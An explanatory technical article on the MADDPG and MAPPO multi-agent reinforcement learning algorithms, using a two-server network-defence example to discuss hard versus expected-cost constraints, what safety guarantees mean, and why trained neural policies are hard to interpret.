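# Limitations of MADDPG and MAPPO in multi-agent reinforcement learning: interpretability and guaranteed constraint satisfaction

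## Cooperative learning agents, hard constraints and interpretability: the basic ideas

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) and MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) are two standard algorithms for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Researchers have tried such methods on robots, traffic lights and the defence of computer networks. Two complaints recur. The trained agents are usually neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain, and the training objective does not ensure that a team always obeys a given rule. How serious these complaints are depends on what "explain" and "ensure" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

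### From one agent to a team

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025) describes for network defence. At each time step, the agent receives information about its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, such as which machines an intruder controls. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, perhaps only an alert, which may be false.

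A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. It may fix one action or give each action a probability. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over all the runs the policy might produce. A policy with an excellent average can still have some terrible runs, which is important for what follows.

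An invented example shows what changes when there is a team. Two redundant servers run the same service, so users notice nothing as long as one is up. Defender A looks after one server and defender B the other. At each step, a defender can either wait or choose "Restore", which removes any intruder from its server but takes the server offline during the restoration. Each defender receives alerts only from its own server. The shared reward favours servers free of intruders. At least one server must be up at every step, without exception.

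The standard model for such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by listing its parts:

- a set of agents, here A and B;
- a set of states, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose combination is the joint action;
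- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the joint action;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a horizon (the number of steps in a run), a discount factor, or both.

A single alert is weak evidence, so an agent does better if it remembers what it has seen and done. In a Dec-POMDP, a policy therefore maps the agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action. Policies that use only the latest observation are simpler, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse.

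Memory is expensive. By Amato's count, an agent with $|\mathbb{A}|$ actions and $|\mathbb{O}|$ possible observations has

$$|\mathbb{A}|^{\frac{|\mathbb{O}|^{H}-1}{|\mathbb{O}|-1}}$$

deterministic policies over $H$ steps. For a defender with two actions and two observations (alert or no alert) this comes to 128 policies over three steps and 32,768 over four. A pair of such defenders has about a billion joint policies over four steps. Nobody searches that space exhaustively for a real network. Learning methods approximate instead, and Amato knows of no method that learns without a model of the environment and provably finds the best joint policy of a Dec-POMDP. So the two algorithms come to the question of constraints without even a general proof that they do well at the thing they were built for, which is reward.

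### Why teams train together and act apart

A single controller that receives every observation and chooses every action would avoid the difficulty. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the controller needs fast, reliable communication at every step. In network defence, an intruder may be able to cut the link.

Leaving each agent to learn alone has a different drawback. B is part of A's environment, and B keeps changing as it learns. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) state formally in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the next state and the reward depend on every agent's actions, so no single agent faces a Markov environment, one whose next state depends only on the present state and that agent's own action.

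Centralised training with decentralised execution is the usual compromise. Training mostly takes place in a simulator, so the training algorithm can use information about every agent and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. MADDPG and MAPPO both do this with an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. The critic can use information about every agent because it is needed only to train the actor.

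The benefit of the central critic is less clear than its popularity suggests. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, actor-critic methods with central critics and with separate critics are equivalent in theory. In experiments they often perform alike, and the central version is sometimes worse. With either kind of critic, defender A must decide at run time whether to restore its server without a message telling it what B is doing.

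### Three kinds of limit

A designer states a rule mathematically by adding a cost function $c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, which depends on the state and the joint action at step $t$. In the example, the cost is 1 when both servers are offline and 0 otherwise. "Keep the cost down" can mean at least three things.

A **hard constraint** must hold at every step of every run:

$$c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

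An **expected-cost constraint** limits the average total over many runs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right] \le d$$

A **chance constraint** limits the probability that a run breaks the rule at all:

$$\Pr\left[c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t\right] \le \delta$$

The rule about the two servers is a hard constraint. In this literature it would also be called a joint constraint on the agents, because whether it holds depends on both defenders. "Joint" has a different meaning in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), where a "joint chance constraint" is a limit that covers all the steps of a run together, however many agents there are.

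At the same probability, a constraint on a whole run is much stricter than one on each step. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write their probabilistic constraint for each time step separately. If a policy satisfies a constraint with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, about 63% of hundred-step runs contain a violation. The meaning of "99% safe" therefore depends on whether the figure describes a step or a run.

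A limit on average damage also does not cap the damage in a single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can go left, gaining one unit of reward and taking one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If damage must stay within five units with probability one, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every run ends with five units of damage. If only expected damage must stay within five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy meets its limit because its damage averages five units, but a sixth of its runs have no damage and about a third have more than five units.

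The two kinds of limit are still related. If each violation has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number below $\delta$ therefore also enforces the chance constraint, as Wachi and colleagues show. The reverse does not hold. For example, a policy that leaves both servers down for a hundred steps in 1% of runs satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but its expected number of violations is one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when violations are discounted, with $\gamma$ below 1 and a run of $T$ steps, a limit of $\delta$ on the expected cost no longer guarantees the chance constraint. The probability of a violation can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. This excess is significant for long runs, but a tighter cost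 limit removes it.

If costs are never negative, limiting the expected cost to zero rules out violations in every run, except perhaps in cases of probability zero, so in theory the three limits coincide. In practice, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a strict bound may ruin the reward. A training algorithm may also miss the zero limit without detecting it, because it estimates expected cost from a finite sample of runs, and the sample average can be zero even when the true average is slightly higher.

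*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision, and notes that they require accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour. Soft constraints suit preferences, and errors from which the system can recover. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safety in this field uses soft constraints, whose main advantage is that they need no explicit model of the environment. This is a good reason to use them in a simulator, but not a reason to expect them to keep a server running at every step.

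### What a guarantee is

From here on, a guarantee means a statement proved under named assumptions. A measured violation rate, however low, is not a guarantee. If a team breaks no rule in 1,000 independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true violation rate is still about 0.3% per run. That bound applies only to conditions like those of the test, and an intruder has an incentive to create different ones.

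Safety proofs also have limits. Brunke and colleagues argue that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about learning in an unknown environment, where nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the environment behaves.

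Vignola and colleagues' method draws many possible versions of the dynamics and requires the policy to respect a cost limit in each. They prove that, with enough draws, the policy meets this limit in every episode of learning with high probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution, that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every dynamics that the prior model allows. The limit applies to expected cost, so a single episode may still exceed it. The proof can also require a large number of draws. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer give safe policies in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

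What a safety guarantee means in practice depends on which kind of limit the proof covers, whether it applies during training or only afterwards, and whether its assumptions are true of the system in question. Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by when the guarantee applies, and many are guaranteed to be safe only once learning has converged. In the two-server example, a proof might assume that a server goes offline only when its defender restores it. If the intruder can also crash servers, the service can still go down even though the proof is valid.

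### What it means to understand a policy

Interpretability has no comparably established formula, so it is more useful to consider three questions that a person responsible for the network might reasonably ask.

*Why did the agent take this action?* Suppose defender A restored its server at step 40. A good answer includes the observations that led to this choice and what A would have done if those observations had been different.

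*What will the policy do in a case nobody has seen yet?* For example, both servers might raise an alert at once after a long quiet spell. Explaining a hundred past actions may not answer this, because the answer requires understanding the rule the policy follows. This is also the question most closely related to safety, since a hard constraint must hold in unseen cases too.

Explaining a team's behaviour involves working out which agent caused an outcome, a question that hardly arises with a single agent. If two defenders, A and B, share one reward, an outage may have come from A's action, B's action, or the combination, and even a perfect explanation of A alone would not show which. Zhou and colleagues observe that trust in a team requires reliable interaction between its policies as well as reliable individual agents, and that team policies grow more complex as agents join.

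People try to answer these questions in two ways. A post-hoc explanation describes why a trained policy behaves as it does without changing the policy, for example by ranking the inputs that most affected an action. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read and check directly, such as a small decision tree that restores a server if it has raised alerts for two steps running and otherwise waits.

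A decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network can serve as an explanation of the network or as its replacement. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it is misleading wherever the two disagree. If an engineer replaces the network with the tree, the tree becomes the policy, so a correct reading of it accurately describes the running system. The tree may earn less reward than the network if it is too small to capture what the network had learned.

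A readable policy can still be unsafe. If both defenders use that tree and both servers raise alerts during the same two steps, both defenders will restore at the same time and the service will go down.

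## How MADDPG and MAPPO train a team

MADDPG and MAPPO both start from actors with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Both algorithms run the team, estimate how a small change in each parameter would alter the expected return, and move the parameters a little in the direction that raises it, called the gradient. They differ mainly in how they estimate the gradient. MADDPG trains a critic to rate actions and adjusts each actor so that its action scores higher. MAPPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

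Estimating the gradient gets harder as a team grows. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MADDPG, illustrates this with $N$ agents that each pick 0 or 1 at random and earn a reward only if all of them pick 1. A single trial provides a learning signal with probability $0.5^N$, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. An agent that picks 1 almost always gets no reward, so the choice looks worthless. A critic that also receives the other agents' actions can attribute the failure to them.

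### MADDPG: following the slope of a critic

MADDPG is the multi-agent version of DDPG, a method for single agents with continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor. Its policies are deterministic, so agent $i$'s actor turns an observation $o_i$ into one action, $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$. To fit the two-server example to this, we assume for now that each defender chooses what fraction of its server's traffic to block.

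Each agent has its own critic,

$$Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N),$$

which estimates agent $i$'s return if the agents take these actions now and follow their policies afterwards. The input $\mathbf{x}$ contains at least the observations of all agents, and may contain further information about the state. Separate critics allow separate rewards, and Lowe and colleagues designed the algorithm for competitive and mixed settings as well as cooperative ones. In their tests, predators chased prey, and two agents tried to exchange a message that a third could not read. With one shared reward, the $N$ critics all estimate the same quantity.

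Giving the critic every agent's actions also deals with part of the moving-environment problem, because the state and all the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, however the policies change. The critic's correct values still shift during training because they depend on what the agents will do later.

Training alternates between acting and updating. While acting, each agent adds random noise to its actor's output, because a deterministic policy would otherwise always choose the same action in the same situation. The algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer, which held up to a million entries in the original experiments. Each entry records the situation, every agent's action and reward, and the situation that followed. After every 100 new entries, the algorithm draws random batches from the buffer and updates the networks.

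The critic comes first. For each stored step, the algorithm computes a target,

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_i\big(\mathbf{x}', \mu'_1(o'_1), \dots, \mu'_N(o'_N)\big),$$

and then changes the critic's parameters to reduce the average of

$$\big(Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y_i\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}'$ and $o'$ are the next situation and the next observations. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the estimate for the next step is 10, the target is 10.5. A critic that predicted 9.5 therefore raises its prediction.

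The primes on $Q'$ and $\mu'$ mark target networks, which are slow-moving copies of the critics and actors. In Lowe and colleagues' settings, each copy moves 1% of the way towards its original after each update. Without the copies, every correction to the critic would immediately shift the target it was supposed to match. The original pseudocode feeds the current observations to the target actors, but the definition of the return requires the next observations, which Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) use in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*.

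Next comes the actor, whose parameters $\theta_i$ change in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

This is the chain rule. The first factor describes how the actor's parameters affect agent $i$'s action, and the second is the slope of the critic with respect to that action. Suppose defender A blocks 30% of its traffic and the critic's slope there is 4. Blocking one percentage point more should then raise the return by about 0.04, so the update pushes the actor's output up. The actor learns about rewards only through the critic, so an error in the critic's slope can move the actor the wrong way.

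In this step, the other agents' actions come from the replay buffer. Defender A therefore improves its response to actions B took earlier in training, which B's current policy might no longer choose. The benefit is that training can reuse old experience. Researchers call such a method off-policy because it learns from data that other versions of the policy produced.

Computing the target requires the policies of all the agents, which are available when the agents are trained together in a simulator. For cases where they are not available, Lowe and colleagues have each agent approximate the others' policies from their observed actions. In a two-agent communication task, this worked as well as using the true policies, even though one of the approximations was fairly inaccurate. They also trained two or three policies per agent and picked one at random for each episode, to keep agents from tailoring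 their behaviour too closely to one opponent.

### When actions have no slope

Defenders A and B can only wait or restore, and there is nothing between the two, so $\nabla_{a_i} Q_i$ does not exist. For discrete messages in their communication tasks, Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth substitute for drawing one option at random. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same device to discrete actions in general. The actor outputs a probability $p_k$ for each action $k$, the algorithm draws random noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution, and the smoothed action has the components

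$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing. Suppose the actor gives waiting a probability of 0.6 and restoring 0.4, and the sampled noise is 0.1 for waiting and 1.0 for restoring. With $\tau = 1$, the result is 38% wait and 62% restore. With $\tau = 0.1$, it is 1% wait and 99% restore, which is close to a definite choice to restore.

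A server cannot be 62% restored, so MADDPG uses the "straight-through" version, which *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) also adopts. This version computes the critic's value from the whole action with the largest component, here "Restore", and uses the smooth form only to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is biased, meaning it is wrong on average and more data does not correct it. The actor relies on the critic's slope between whole actions, although the critic has trained only on the whole actions themselves.

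A low temperature reduces this bias but can make the gradients extreme. It also reduces exploration, because in the discrete case the random draw replaces the added noise. Tilbury and colleagues report that an earlier benchmark found MADDPG markedly worse in grid worlds, where actions are discrete, and named the bias as a possible cause. They tested four alternative estimators on nine such tasks. The best, the Gapped Straight-Through estimator, learned faster than the original and achieved up to 55% higher returns, which suggests that MADDPG's poor reputation in grid worlds is partly due to the estimator. Actions in network defence are almost all discrete, so the choice of estimator matters for any comparison in that field.

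### MAPPO: comparing outcomes with predictions

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) set out to carefully test PPO, an existing method, rather than invent a new one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO for single agents in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Yu and colleagues call it MAPPO when the critic receives information from the whole team.

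A MAPPO actor is stochastic. For discrete actions, it outputs a probability for each action, and the algorithm samples from these probabilities, so discrete actions need no special treatment. Each round of training starts by collecting a new batch of runs under the current policy. The algorithm makes several passes over this batch to update the networks, then discards it. Researchers classify this as on-policy learning, although from the second pass onwards the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the data.

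MAPPO's critic, $V(s)$, has an easier job than MADDPG's. It estimates the return from a situation without taking the agents' actions as input. The algorithm uses it to judge how each step turned out:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the critic predicted a return of 10 before the step and predicts 10 again after it, and the reward in between was 1, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the result is $1 + 9.9 - 10 = 0.9$. The step went better than expected. An action can also take a while to show its effects, so the advantage of an action adds up the later surprises with decreasing weight:

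$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is generalised advantage estimation. In Yu and colleagues' settings, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and a surprise ten steps later still has 54% of its full weight. A larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend more on the rewards the team received, which are noisy, and less on the critic, which may be wrong.

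An actor could now simply raise the probability of every action with a positive advantage. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeating this over the same data often changes the policy destructively. They measure the change with a ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)},$$

the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the algorithm collected the data. Each sample then contributes to the objective

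$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the interval by the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose defender A restored its server, and the old policy had given that action a probability of 0.40. The table shows this sample under four possible updates.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the probability of restoring |
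|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | still pushes it up |
| +2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | pushes it down |

In the second row, the action was good and its probability has already risen by half. Raising it further does not increase the objective, because the clipped term stays at 2.4. The last row shows why the formula takes the smaller term. The action was bad but its probability has risen anyway, perhaps because of other samples, and the unclipped term still provides a gradient that lowers it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives the exact gradient and confirms that a sample stops contributing only when the ratio is above the interval and the advantage is positive, or below the interval and the advantage is negative.

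Clipping makes training more stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Clipping is not a safety limit, because it applies only to the difference between one version of the policy and the next. A policy that takes both servers down can pass through training with every ratio inside the interval. Clipping does not strictly limit that difference either. A clipped sample no longer contributes to the gradient, but the other samples change the same parameters and can move its ratio further outside the interval.

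For a batch of $B$ samples and $n$ agents, MAPPO's full objective for the actor is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i^{(k)} \hat{A}_i^{(k)},\; \text{clip}(\rho_i^{(k)}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i^{(k)}\big) + \sigma\, S\big[\pi_\theta(o_i^{(k)})\big]\Big].$$

The last term is an entropy bonus, weighted by $\sigma$. The entropy $S$ is high when the actor spreads probability over many actions, so the bonus keeps the agents exploring.

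The critic trains on the same batch. Its parameters $\phi$ change so as to reduce

$$\max\Big[\big(V_\phi(s) - \hat{R}\big)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\phi(s), V_{\text{old}}(s)-\epsilon, V_{\text{old}}(s)+\epsilon) - \hat{R}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The clipped term discourages the critic, too, from changing much in one round.

### The choices that made PPO work for teams

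Yu and colleagues attribute much of MAPPO's performance to practical details, including value normalisation. The returns the critic predicts can change drastically as the team improves, so the algorithm keeps a running mean and standard deviation of them, trains the critic on standardised values, and converts its outputs back when computing advantages. Normalisation was critical in one navigation task, where returns ranged from below −200 to 0, and it did not hurt performance in any of their experiments.

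The critic's input also affects performance. Lowe and colleagues join all the agents' observations into one long input, which grows with the team. Yu and colleagues found this ineffective in SMAC, particularly on maps with many agents. SMAC is a set of StarCraft battles in which a team of units fights scripted opponents. The simulator's summary of the state worked better, but it lacked details such as which actions an agent has available. Adding the agent's own observation gave strong results.

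Third, agents with the same kinds of observations and actions usually share one actor and one critic, so each agent's experience trains all of them. On the hard SMAC map MMM2, teams with shared networks won 90.6% of their games, while teams with separate networks won 13.0%. On an easy map, they won 100% and 99.1%. But in the two-server example, if A and B share an actor and nothing in their inputs tells them apart, identical alerts give them identical probabilities. When the actor restores with probability 0.5, both servers go offline together a quarter of the time.

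MAPPO tolerates less data reuse than single-agent PPO. Yu and colleagues recommend at most ten passes over each batch for difficult tasks, and an $\epsilon$ below 0.2. They hypothesise that smaller changes in each agent's policy give its teammates a more stable environment to learn in. They describe their work as primarily empirical and did not analyse the theory behind this.

### The two algorithms compared

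| | MADDPG | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Intended setting | Cooperative, competitive or mixed | Cooperative, with one shared reward |
| Policy | Deterministic, with a random relaxation for discrete actions | Stochastic |
| Training data | Off-policy, from a replay buffer | On-policy, from fresh batches with limited reuse |
| Critic's input | All observations and all actions, and optionally more of the state | Team-wide state, usually with the agent's own observation, but no current actions |
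| Critic's output | Value of a joint action, one critic per agent | Value of a situation |
| How the critic trains the actor | Through its slope with respect to the agent's action | As a baseline for judging outcomes |
| Exploration | Added noise, or the random draw for discrete actions | Sampling from the policy, plus an entropy bonus |
| What agents share | The replay buffer; actors and critics are separate in the original | Usually one actor and one critic among similar agents |

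Agents can share networks or use separate ones in both MADDPG and MAPPO. Yu and colleagues shared networks in their version of MADDPG as well as in MAPPO, but trained MAPPO with separate networks when the agents had different roles.

MADDPG and MAPPO assign credit within a team differently because their critics train the actors differently. MADDPG updates A using the critic's gradient with respect to A's action while holding B's action fixed, so the gradient isolates A's contribution, as far as the critic is accurate. In MAPPO, if the critic's input is the same for every agent, all agents receive the same advantage. Suppose A sensibly waits while B needlessly restores a clean server, and the result is worse than the critic predicted. The update then makes both actions less likely, even though A's was sensible. Over many samples, such errors average out.

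The scores in the original papers are now mainly of historical interest. In Lowe and colleagues' communication task, one agent names a landmark and the other has to go there. MADDPG teams succeeded in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for independent DDPG agents. Four years later, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO beat MADDPG on the same task and was comparable on two others. On most SMAC maps, they found that MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX, then a leading method. They tuned the competing algorithms with equal effort, but all their tasks had discrete actions, for which MADDPG depends on the biased estimator.

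Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of algorithms on cooperative tasks without scripted opponents, such as warehouse work and joint cooking. On these tasks, many methods with leading results on SMAC and a football simulator could fall behind standard baselines. MADDPG has particular difficulty with large teams because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the critic's estimation error grows with the number of agents.

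### What remains after training

When training ends, the engineer installs the actors. In the two-server example, each server gets its own network or a copy of a shared one. A recurrent actor, as used in many of Yu and colleagues' experiments, also carries an internal memory from step to step.

After training, a MADDPG actor no longer needs exploration noise. A MAPPO actor still outputs probabilities, so the engineer has to decide whether to sample from them or always take the most probable action. With sampling, the agent can take any action to which the network gives a nonzero probability, unless an action mask outside the network rules it out.

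The critic is normally not deployed after training. A MADDPG critic takes every agent's observation and action as input, so it could not run on one server without a connection to the others. Even with a connection, it would be poorly suited to monitoring safety, because it predicts total reward, which can be high despite a brief outage if the rewards elsewhere are large enough.

Neither algorithm tracks broken rules separately during training. Both objectives contain the reward, and MAPPO's also includes an entropy bonus. A designer who wants to discourage outages can subtract a penalty from the reward, but the algorithm then treats the result like any other reward. Lowe and colleagues penalised collisions this way in a navigation task. Their trained MADDPG teams collided less often than the DDPG teams but still averaged 0.209 collisions per episode with three agents and 1.366 with six. *Safety-Contract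 Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) had to add cost terms that standard MAPPO lacks to hold it to limits on downtime in simulated network defence.

Neither algorithm learns a model of the environment. Both use recorded steps to learn which actions tend to yield high returns. The critics estimate returns, and MADDPG's optional approximations of other agents' policies predict only what those agents will do. After training, the engineer therefore has no component that can predict whether the service will go down if A and B both restore now. A simulator could predict this, but neither algorithm produces one. A safety proof's assumptions about the environment have to come from elsewhere.

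The neural network itself is not a requirement of either method. MAPPO's update needs the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters. MADDPG's needs the gradient of the action, or of its smoothed substitute. Any policy with such gradients will do. Defender A could, for example, restore with probability

$$\pi(\text{Restore}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wk + b)}},$$

where $k$ is the number of consecutive alerts. When A restores, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is simply $(1 - \pi(\text{Restore}))\,k$, and MAPPO could train this two-parameter rule exactly as it trains a network. A person could read the result at a glance. It would probably defend the server less well, since it ignores everything except the run of alerts. An ordinary decision tree is harder to train this way, because a small change in one of its thresholds usually changes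 no decision at all and so produces no gradient.

Related algorithms give the engineer similar components. Independent PPO (IPPO) is MAPPO with a critic that receives only local observations, and its actors have the same form. Yu and colleagues found that the two performed similarly on most SMAC maps, although in five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and IPPO 20.75. QMIX has no actor. Each agent has a network that scores its possible actions from local information, and during training a second network combines the scores of the chosen actions into a value for the whole team. The combination is monotonic, meaning that a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's value, so each agent can choose its highest-scoring action without consulting the others. At deployment, the agents use only their scoring networks, again without a separate cost or a model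 of the environment.

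## Why the trained policies are hard to interpret

An engineer can read every parameter of a trained actor and compute exactly what it will do for any given observation. But the parameters do not explain the action in a way a person can follow, and there are usually far too many possible observations to test them all. A team of agents is harder to interpret, and some of the added difficulty would remain even if each agent's policy were easy to understand.

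CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated network-defence benchmark, illustrates the scale involved. Five "blue" agents protect an enterprise network against "red" intruders for 500 steps while simulated users try to work. According to the official description, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, four of the agents are assigned one zone of the network each, and the fifth is assigned three.

### Computation spread over many weights

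The fifth agent's observation has 210 entries. One entry gives the phase of the mission and takes three values, and the other 209 are bits. Silva puts the number of actions at up to 242 for one agent. Suppose that the actor has two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is small for a neural network. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The actor then has

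$$(210\cdot 64+64)+(64\cdot 64+64)+(64\cdot 242+242)=33{,}394$$

parameters. A single alert bit affects the score for restoring a particular host along 64 × 64 = 4,096 paths. If the units use the common ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero, the other inputs determine which of these paths are open. The weight $w$ in the two-parameter rule for defender A had a plain meaning: how much each further alert raises the tendency to restore. None of the 33,394 parameters here has a meaning of that kind on its own.

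A policy would be easier to interpret if each hidden unit stood for something a person could name, such as "an intruder controls a server". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small networks and synthetic data to investigate why this often fails. When features of the input are rarely active, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference between them. One unit may then respond to several unrelated things. This seems likely in a CAGE actor that compresses 210 inputs, many of them usually zero, into 64 units, although that is an inference from toy networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that networks may use concepts people have no word for.

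Even a complete analysis of a network's weights may not yield a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. Larger networks had more. Having many explanations may matter less if an explanation need only predict the network's behaviour and help people control it, a view Méloux and colleagues take seriously. This view is weaker where tests cannot cover every case, because two interpretations that agree on every tested input may differ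 on an untested one.

The engineer can still partly explain why an agent took an action by changing one alert, running the actor again and seeing whether the action changes. There are only 209 single bits to flip, but the decision may depend on a combination of bits, and there are 21,736 pairs and about 1.5 million triples. Some changes also produce observations that cannot occur, such as an agent in two zones at once.

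### Why listing the inputs fails

The engineer cannot eliminate unseen cases by running the actor on every possible observation, because there are too many. The fifth agent's 210 entries allow $3 \times 2^{209}$ combinations, or about $2.5 \times 10^{63}$. Most of these never occur, because some entries are fixed labels and others follow from the mission phase. However, 96 of the bits are alerts, two for each of 48 places where a host may be. If every place holds a host, the alerts alone can form $2^{96}$ patterns, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. A computer testing a billion patterns a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to test them all.

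Each of the other four agents has an observation of only 92 entries, 32 of which are alert bits. Together with the firewall settings and the mission phase, these bits give at most 6.6 trillion combinations, which the same computer could try in about two hours. It could check a simple rule for one of these agents, such as "never restore a host that has no alert", although nobody could read the full list. The observation also has room for 32 bits of messages from teammates, and if the agents use them all, trying every combination would take about 900,000 years.

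Testing a sample of cases is feasible but gives a weaker result. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model can do something, but not that it cannot. A test may catch the fifth agent restoring a server that has no alert. If it does not, the engineer still does not know whether some other pattern of alerts would make the agent do this.

### Memory

A recurrent actor's action depends on its internal memory as well as on the latest observation. The gated recurrent unit, which Silva's larger system uses to track the opponent, updates each number in memory as follows:

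$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new value, which replaces a fraction $z_t$ (between 0 and 1) of the old one. If $z_t$ stayed at 0.1, about 35% of an old value would remain after ten steps and 1.5% after forty. In a trained network, $z_t$ changes with the observations and the memory, so some old values fade at once and others last.

Suppose defender A restores its server at step 40 because of an alert at step 12. The observation at step 40 does not show that alert, and the numbers in the policy's memory have no labels. To find the reason, the engineer has to trace the alert's effect through 28 memory updates. Predicting the policy's action in a new case is also harder, because the action can depend on the whole history of observations. Even if each observation only records whether there was an alert, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories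 of 40 steps.

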